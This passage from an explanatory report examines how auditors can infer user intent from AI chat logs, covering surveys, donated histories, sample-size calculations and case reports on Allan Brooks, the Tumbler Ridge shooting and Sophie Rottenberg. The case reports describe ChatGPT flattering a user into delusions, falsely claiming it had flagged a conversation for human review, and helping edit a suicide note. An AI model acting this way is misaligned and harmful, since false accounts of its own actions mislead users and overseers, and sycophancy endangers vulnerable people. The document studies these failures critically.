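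In most published studies, researchers ask users about themselves, not about particular conversations. The father in the phone example might truthfully say that he uses an assistant mainly for recipes, which wouldn't help an auditor understand his question about the phone. Questions asked during use would help more, but people skip them. *Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026) describes BizChat, a tool that helps people write business plans. BizChat showed consenting users a short survey before it wrote the plan and another before they exported it, and let them skip both with a single button. The first survey got 10 responses and the second got four. The second also missed everyone who gave up before exporting a plan, the users an auditor looking for failures would most like to hear from.

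### Emotional use of ChatGPT

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined several of these designs. They ran automatic classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, without any person reading them. The classifiers looked for 25 signs of emotional use, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT calling the user "honey". The researchers compared power users, who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day, with a random sample of the mode's users.

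The researchers used a pop-up survey to ask both groups how they saw ChatGPT, and linked the answers to accounts. Of the 4,076 responses, 1,743 came from power users. The two groups gave similar answers, and power users were only slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend. The difference was larger in the logs, where power users triggered the classifiers more often, and for some signs more than twice as often.

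People may not notice how emotional their conversations have become, or may not like to say so. The survey and the logs also covered different people. The survey was a pop-up that anyone could ignore, and it appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones. The classifiers could also have exaggerated the difference, because if power users had longer conversations, a classifier had more chances to find something in each one.

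The researchers could compare survey answers with classifier results for about 400 people. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend had a larger share of their conversations flagged for expressing affection and for seeking support. This is one of the few checks of log labels against users' own accounts, and it supports using the classifiers to compare groups. It can't show that any particular flag was right, and considering ChatGPT a friend is an attitude, not a reason for starting a conversation.

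The second part was a four-week randomised trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses the 981 people who completed it, out of 2,539 recruited. The researchers told participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, though some used it for less, and the trial produced more than 300,000 messages. Each person was randomly assigned to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice, which made nine groups of about 109 people each.

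The table gives the main regression coefficients, adjusted for how people scored at the start. A positive number means more of the problem:

| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal topics, against a free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Neutral voice, against text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice, against text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
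| Longer daily use | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The last row is the weakest evidence of cause and effect, because in practice participants decided for themselves how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked for longer. The researchers adjusted the voice results for time spent, but the engaging voice kept people talking for longer (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text). Comparing people who talked for equally long therefore undoes some of the random assignment. In a second analysis, the advantages of voice shrank or disappeared among heavier users.

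Self-reports again differed from the logs among people assigned personal topics. These participants triggered the emotional classifiers more often than the other groups, but reported less emotional dependence than people who could choose their topics freely. They brought up their feelings because the researchers had given them prompts such as "Help me reflect on my most treasured memory." An annotator who saw only the log might have concluded that a lonely person was turning to ChatGPT for comfort.

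Participants were on average less lonely after four weeks, but everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the improvement could have come from the season or the holidays. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) included a comparison group in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness (β = −0.10, p = 0.03) and increased the time people spent with others. Participants knew which group they were in, though, and those who gave up AI for two weeks may have wanted to believe that it helped.

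Even so, the result matters to auditors because 84.4% of the participants said they used AI mostly for productivity. During the break, some of them asked other people for help with tasks they would have given to AI. If using ChatGPT for such tasks does make people lonelier, the log will contain a well-answered question about a spreadsheet, for example, but no record that the user might otherwise have asked a colleague.

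### What scientists do and what they value

In November 2026, Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) compared 207,049 research sessions with a survey of 528 scientists. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the split as 128,914 sessions on Claude and 78,135 on Claude Code. The sessions came from consumer plans in August and September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports these shares:

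| Task | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions | Estimated share of researchers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 33.7% | 48.1% | 27.6% |
| Data gathering | 11.5% | 11.9% | 28.6% |
| Ideation and hypothesis generation | 4.2% | 2.1% | 7.1% |

The surveyed scientists ranked ideation as most important to research results and data gathering second. At first sight, they use Claude least for the work they ranked highest.

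But the survey measured importance, while the logs counted sessions. A biologist might have the idea for an experiment on the bus and then spend 40 sessions analysing the results. She could rate ideation as important even though few of her sessions involve it. The estimates of researchers' time are a better comparison, and they make the gap in ideation look smaller. Ideation takes about 7% of researchers' time and accounts for about 4% of Claude sessions. The gap is larger for data gathering, probably because much of it is physical work that Claude can't do, such as collecting soil samples.

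Anthropic also suggests that some scientists prefer to come up with their own ideas or think AI is bad at it, and that some ideation happens in sessions labelled as something else. If the biologist asks Claude to plot her results and then wonders why one group of mice did so badly, the session may count as data analysis even if that question leads to her next experiment. The share of ideation also depends on the product, and it was 8% of sessions in a separate sample from Claude Science. The survey respondents were mostly active AI users in the life and health sciences, so their priorities may also differ from those of the users in the sessions.

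A day later, OpenAI published a similar study, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), which analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Scientists who were exploring new directions often asked ChatGPT to propose ideas, while those working on a specific question usually brought their own ideas and asked for criticism or improvements. Counting "ideation" as a single task would hide this difference.

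Because people had enrolled in the plan as academic researchers, OpenAI also had information about them from outside the conversations. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues at Google and several universities had to use a series of classifiers to pick out scientific work from 15 million Gemini interactions for *AI in Science* (2026). Their survey of more than 600 scientists was a separate source of data. To find out why sessions and priorities differ, a provider could show scientists a random sample of their own sessions and ask what each one was for.

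### Donated histories

Outside researchers can get both conversations and survey answers if users donate their chat histories. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected data from 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The users requested their data from OpenAI under European data protection law, donated their conversations and filled in a survey. The most common purpose they gave was learning and education, at 71%. That describes their use in general, so a researcher still couldn't tell whether a particular question about the French Revolution came from a student, a parent helping with homework or someone watching a film.

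Researchers sometimes give up the chance to question donors in order to protect them. For *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), 36 American undergraduates donated their full account exports for $10 each. Full exports are better than excerpts because students can't select only their most respectable conversations. But the researchers collected no demographic details and kept no record of which student had supplied which log, so nobody can go back and ask a student whether ChatGPT wrote an essay or only checked it.

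Donors also differ from other users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and asked them to donate their chats. People who disclosed more about themselves, were single, had used chatbots for longer or had lower wellbeing were more likely to donate, so the donated chats overrepresent them. The researchers used a Heckman model, which estimates each person's chance of donating and uses it to adjust the results. The adjustment depends on assumptions about people's unmeasured reasons for donating, and it can't restore messages that donors removed before sending their files.

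Researchers can learn a purpose that a donor never stated by linking the donated history to another record. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) linked ChatGPT histories to people's records of paid studies on Prolific. If someone pastes a survey question into ChatGPT while taking that survey, the two records together show why. The researchers recontacted earlier donors and got histories from 425 of the 767 people they could approach (55%). They call this group "multiply selected" because its members had agreed to donate more than once. The consent form also said that the researchers might link answers to earlier research records. Anyone who regularly had ChatGPT do their paid surveys had good reason not to take part, so the true rate of AI-assisted submissions may be higher than the one they found.

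### Interviews and surveys linked to Claude accounts

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes interviews that its AI interviewer held with Claude users in December 2025, in 159 countries and 70 languages. The interviewer asked about their hopes, fears and experience of AI. Kirchner points out in *AI Use* that only AI users took part, which probably helps explain why they saw more advantages than disadvantages.

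Anthropic says it may combine people's answers in interviews since 23 March 2026 with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude, using automated techniques that group related answers. This could show whether people who say they use Claude to learn have different conversations from those who say they want to save time. It would be less useful for checking intent, because a summary may not include the request an auditor wants to understand.

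Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use*, published in December 2026, links survey answers to usage data more directly. It found that how people approached AI tended to be more closely related to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026), the company surveyed 2,192 people in March, followed up with 624 of them in September, and matched their answers to their usage. The survey measured "intentionality", which means using AI deliberately rather than out of habit, and so differs from intent. Intentionality correlated at 0.36 with self-knowledge and 0.17 with life satisfaction. Time spent on Claude.ai had almost no relationship with any measure of wellbeing.

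The method may explain part of that contrast. People rated their intentionality and wellbeing in the same survey, so those who tend to answer positively would raise the correlation between the two. The minutes came from the logs and weren't affected by this. Anthropic could check by looking in the logs for signs of habitual use, such as people opening Claude many times a day and typing very little.

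In the same survey, 38% of people said they sometimes turned to AI out of habit. If an auditor asks these users why they started one of those conversations, they may invent a reason because they didn't have one.

### Can auditors trust the answers?

Nonresponse is usually a bigger problem than sample size. Suppose a provider asks users whether a request was for schoolwork, one in 20 answers, and 20% of those say yes. The true share could be anywhere from 1%, if none of the nonrespondents were doing schoolwork, to 96%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but a million more answers at the same response rate wouldn't rule them out. It would be better to randomly select a few hundred nonrespondents and pay them enough that most of them answer.

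Memory is another source of error. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asks the company's own staff to estimate what percentage of their work involved AI 12 months earlier. Few people could answer that accurately, though answering in bands of 20 percentage points makes it easier. Scientists in the Google survey reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI, an estimate that required them to imagine a week without it. Questions about intent are easier to answer if users are asked soon after the conversation and can see it again.

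Honest people can misreport their reasons when the reasons are embarrassing, and people who mean harm have much more to lose by telling the truth. A stalker won't admit in a pop-up survey that he is stalking someone. Anthropic's terms say that its Trust and Safety team may review interview sessions flagged under its usage policy, which is a sensible precaution but gives him another reason to lie. The easiest lie for him is to say he is a worried parent, and an auditor who treated survey answers as true would then train a classifier to label stalkers as parents.

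Asking users about their intent can change their behavior. If an assistant asks "What do you need this for?" before it replies, a novelist may feel accused and leave, while a stalker may learn to give a false explanation. Asking after the reply avoids some of this. To measure the effect, the provider can ask a random half of users and check whether they return less often or write differently than the other half.

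### How many answers would be enough?

An auditor could use people's answers to calibrate a classifier, in other words to measure how often it is right about their purpose. Suppose first that everyone answers truthfully and that those who answer are typical. To estimate a share *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about this many answers:

n = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

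Take a common purpose, such as schoolwork, behind 20% of requests, and a rare one, such as spying on a partner, behind 0.1%. The second row of the table uses the same formula for the classifier's sensitivity. If that is around 80%, measuring it to within 10 percentage points takes about 62 people who really had the purpose:

| Aim | Common purpose (20%) | Rare purpose (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the share to within 15% of its value | 680 answers | 171,000 answers |
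| Find 62 true cases to measure sensitivity | 310 answers | 62,000 answers |

A university team could collect the answers needed for the first column. To get the 62,000 needed for the second, a provider would have to ask 1.2 million people if one in 20 replied, which a company with a billion users could do in a day.

Questioning mainly users whom the classifier has flagged reduces the number of answers needed to measure how often its flags are correct, but not the number needed to find the cases it misses. Suppose the classifier flags 1% of requests and catches 80% of the rare cases, and 8% of its flags are correct. Then 1,000 answers from flagged users would measure that 8% to within about 2 points. The missed cases make up only one in 4,950 unflagged requests, so finding ten of them would take almost 50,000 more answers.

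These figures also depend on people answering truthfully, and when a purpose is rare, even a few false answers can distort the estimate. Suppose 10,000 people answer, ten of them are spying on a partner, and half of the ten admit it. If one in 200 of the others ticks that box by mistake or as a joke, there will be about 50 false reports and five true ones. The estimated rate will be 0.55%, more than five times the true rate of 0.1%. Surveying more people would not correct this error, but it would make the auditor more confident in the estimate.

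Survey researchers use a method called randomised response for embarrassing questions. Each person tosses a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise answers honestly. A "yes" therefore doesn't incriminate anyone, so people have less reason to lie. The method works well for a purpose behind 20% of requests, which raises the share of "yes" answers from 50% to 60%. But a purpose behind 0.1% of requests raises the share only to 50.05%, and the auditor would need about 3.8 million answers to distinguish that from 50%.

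## Case reports: single logs read after something went wrong

Occasionally an event outside the log reveals what a user intended or what happened to them. Someone may then read that user's whole log, already knowing the outcome.

Case reports fill gaps that aggregate studies leave. A complete log shows how one person got from a first question to a crisis three weeks later, whereas Clio summarizes each conversation separately. Relatives, doctors and court files can add details that the person never typed. An investigator can also check whether the provider's detectors flagged anything and how its staff responded.

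### A million words from Allan Brooks

In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks that he had made a great mathematical discovery and that the fate of the world was in his hands. Over nearly a month, it told him that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet, encouraged him to build a tractor beam and urged him to warn the US National Security Agency. Brooks later let Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, analyse the conversations, which run to more than a million words (Adler, 2025, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*). Reading them once at 250 words a minute would take about 67 hours.

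Adler ran some of OpenAI's own classifiers over part of the log. The classifiers came from a study of emotional use that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two months before Brooks's experience. In a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing unwavering agreement with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*.

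These rates are good evidence that OpenAI already had tools that could detect this behaviour, but weaker evidence that the tools would have distinguished Brooks from other users. To find out, someone would have to run the same classifiers on the logs of healthy people who used ChatGPT as heavily as he did.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation at the time, not for cases like these.

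When Brooks realised that the discovery was worthless, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know what had happened. ChatGPT promised to "escalate this conversation internally right now". Hours later, it said it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was marked for human review. These claims were false, because ChatGPT cannot request a human review or see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation. Adler confirmed this with OpenAI by email. Someone with only the transcript could have concluded that OpenAI's staff had received repeated warnings.

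This is a failure whatever the user's purpose, like the false delivery times that OpenAI's judges found, and auditors can search for it in other logs. Adler mentions another distressed user, who died in April 2025 believing that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team to report severe psychological harm. After some automated messages, he got a reply about how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. He objected, and the next reply contained general advice about errors in ChatGPT's answers. A third attempt got no further. The clearest evidence of harm was in the support inbox, so an audit limited to chat logs would miss it. A provider could ask people who complain for permission to match their complaints to their conversations, but this would still miss people who remain deluded, since they have no reason to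 complain.

### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the user's account in June 2025. Human reviewers banned it for breaking OpenAI's rules, but did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral to the police. According to Israel National News, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. Employees disagreed about whether the messages pointed to a real threat, and some wanted to alert the Canadian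 authorities.

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April, and people who were present at the shooting filed 30 more complaints in September. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, describes the main allegations and the reply from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. This table sets them beside O'Leary's letter:

| Question | OpenAI's position | The plaintiffs' allegation |
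|---|---|---|
| What did the automated system find? | A violation of the usage policy | "Gun violence activity and planning" |
| What did the reviewers conclude? | The account fell short of the threshold for a referral | It posed a credible threat to real people, and the police should know |
| Why did nobody call the police? | Public relations played no part, and the head of global affairs was not involved | The global affairs team overruled the safety team |

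Jung (2026), a South Korean lawyer writing for iNews24, points out that nobody has yet proved how specific the messages were, who made the decision or whether a report would have prevented the attack. The plaintiffs are asking for the conversations and OpenAI's internal records. Outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI applied its own threshold correctly until they can read both.

After the ban, the user opened a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting people who return after a ban, but it found this account only after the attacker's name became public. Until then, OpenAI's staff knew only about the banned account, so they didn't see what the user wrote in the second one.

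By the time of O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had adopted its current, more flexible criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts were helping its staff with difficult cases. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and regular reviews of the threshold for automated flags.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes later changes to ChatGPT, which OpenAI announced in October 2026. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever a user's age or reason for asking. Applying this rule doesn't require guessing anyone's intent, but historians will also get less detail. Another change will require some guessing, because it makes ChatGPT more cautious with people whose recent chats show warning signs of violence.

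O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the banned account to the police if it discovered the account today. This claim is hard to assess because everyone at the company now knows what the user went on to do. OpenAI could test it by mixing the June 2025 conversations with those of several hundred other people it banned for violent content, removing the names, and giving them all to reviewers who wouldn't recognise the case. The new criteria would be good at picking out this account if the reviewers referred it and 5% of the others, but very loose if they referred it and 60% of the others.

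### Reporting sooner means reporting more people

Giansante argues in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that AI companies should not be allowed to choose their own threshold. Banks have a legal duty to report suspected money laundering, and health professionals have duties when a patient poses a serious threat. AI companies have no comparable duty in Canada, and Giansante thinks leaving the decision to them will favour inaction. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are those who profit from them.

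The police can also act on weaker evidence than a provider can, because they can gather more by checking whether there are guns in the house, speaking to the family and looking up earlier incidents. An officer who already knows the household may be able to interpret a few days of violent scenarios that OpenAI's staff might find ambiguous.

The main argument against earlier reporting is the number of people who would never have hurt anyone. Suppose 10,000 accounts a year contain what looks like planning for violence, and ten of their users will carry out an attack:

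| Threshold | Accounts referred | Future attackers among them | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 200 | 2 | 198 |
| Loose | 5,000 | 8 | 4,992 |

The looser threshold adds six attackers and 4,794 other people to those reported to the police, or about 800 other people for each attacker. If the police stop half of these attackers, about 1,600 other people are reported for each attack prevented. Many people would accept 1,600 phone calls to prevent another Tumbler Ridge, but far fewer would accept 1,600 armed searches, some of them in the homes of disturbed teenagers. Choosing a sensible threshold therefore requires knowing what the police do with the reports.

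The only figure OpenAI has published so far is that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. It gave no breakdown, and Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that there is no baseline to compare the figure with. Regular reports are due to begin in early 2027. They would be much more useful if they included how many accounts OpenAI's staff considered referring and what the police found.

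OpenAI reports far more people for child exploitation. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for such cases from January to June 2026, or about 63,000 a quarter. A reviewer can often recognise sexual images of children as illegal without knowing why the user has them, but a description of a shooting is usually legal, and whether it is a warning depends on the writer's intent.

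Jung explains that a provider may face a negligence claim if it stays silent about a user and a privacy claim if it reports them. Actively searching for threats may also increase a provider's responsibility, which would give providers a reason to search less. A law could remove that incentive by requiring providers to search for threats and protecting those that report in good faith, but it would then have to set the threshold that OpenAI now sets for itself.

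### Waiting for a reviewer

A looser threshold helps only if someone reads the conversation in time. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that a "small team" reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others, and can ban their accounts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that is responsible for millions of messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing material.

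In its public statements, OpenAI defends its reviewers' training and motives. In April 2026, it said they work under confidentiality rules, set aside low-risk cases and pass a limited number on for deeper investigation. Replying to the lawsuits, Kwon praised staff who have to make decisions they may think about for the rest of their lives. Neither statement includes how long a flagged conversation waits before anyone opens it.

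Suppose automated systems flag 1,000 conversations a day and the team can read 900. After 90 days, 9,000 conversations are waiting, and if the team reads them in order, a new one will reach a reviewer ten days later. A threshold of "imminent" risk is then of little use, because someone who planned to act that weekend will already have done so. Reading the most urgent cases first would help, but software has to identify them, and OpenAI accepts that users may not mention the timing. Reviewers also can't read every long log in full, since one the length of Brooks's would take a reviewer more than a week and a half.

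Auditors should therefore ask for the median and longest waiting times, and for the number of flagged conversations that nobody ever reads.

### A log found after a death

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents knew she was anxious and depressed, but she had not told them, her best friend or her therapist how serious it was. Months after her death, the friend asked to see Rottenberg's laptop and found almost 1,800 pages of conversations with ChatGPT, which Rottenberg had used as a therapist named Harry. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) draws on the log and interviews with her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley.

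ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line to a user who later died, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* that ChatGPT also helped edit her suicide note. An auditor could call editing the note a failure without settling whether ChatGPT contributed to her death.

Reiley believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. That is plausible, since her daughter could share her thoughts with the chatbot instead, but the log can't show whether she would otherwise have confided in a friend or in nobody. Futurism's *Matter of Life and Death* recounts Reiley's suggestion that her daughter may also have held back from her human therapist for fear of being committed to hospital. If so, she might have told nothing to a chatbot known to alert the authorities either, and the log would then have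 contained no warning.

A less drastic option is to let users choose who hears about a crisis. In April 2026, OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact, whom it could notify if the user seemed to need support. Users would be less likely to feel betrayed by a message to someone they had chosen, but anyone who didn't name a contact would go without this protection.

In October 2026, Reiley criticised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for refusing to let researchers have dead users' conversations without those users' consent. Researchers do need logs with known outcomes. OpenAI could ask users for consent now, as people register to be organ donors. Building a collection would take years, and users who agree may differ from those who refuse, but nobody would have to overrule a dead person's wishes.

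Reiley also gave ChatGPT the manuscript of her book about her daughter and asked it to judge its own conduct. It replied that it had done wrong and that an apology was warranted, but that this did not prove it had caused the death. Wrongdoing and causation are indeed separate questions, but ChatGPT's answer adds no evidence on either, because its only information about the case came from the manuscript and models often agree with whoever is asking.

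### Logs that nobody reads

People read Brooks's, Rottenberg's and the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations because something had gone wrong. Once the outcome is known, an ambiguous remark can look like an obvious warning. A million or more ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Most of them will not die by suicide, and nobody will search their laptops for an explanation, though some of their logs may look very much like Rottenberg's.

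The 19 delusional-spiral logs discussed earlier had the same problem, because everyone in that study had come to harm. An investigator can't tell from an attacker's log alone whether its warning signs are rare among people who wrote about violence and never hurt anyone.

For a fair comparison, researchers have to choose the accounts before anyone knows what the users went on to do. They could take every account that the detectors flagged for violence in one month, and add a random sample of unflagged accounts to look for cases the detectors missed. After two years, they would check police, court and death records. Reviewers who don't know the outcomes would then read each log only up to the day the provider had to make its decision. This would show how often flagged users act violently, and whether reviewers can tell which ones will.

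Attackers are so rare that even a study of 10,000 flagged accounts might include only a handful. A smaller study can start with every known attacker's log and compare each one with 20 logs of similar length and from the same period, all from flagged users who did not attack. This can show which signs are more common among attackers, but not how likely a flagged user is to attack, because the researchers chose the ratio of one to 20.

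Interventions complicate any such comparison. If the police visit a flagged user and take away his guns, and no attack follows, the report will look like a false alarm even though it may have saved lives. Researchers should therefore record what the police found as well as whether anyone was hurt. They should also analyse banned users separately, since a ban may calm some people, enrage others and lead others to switch to a different chatbot.

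The comparison also needs a record of what reviewers thought at the time. Jung recommends that companies settle in advance who makes these decisions and on what criteria, and keep the reasons where nobody can change them later. Without such a record, the OpenAI staff who argued about the account in June 2025 will have to reconstruct their views from memory, after learning about the shooting and with lawsuits under way.
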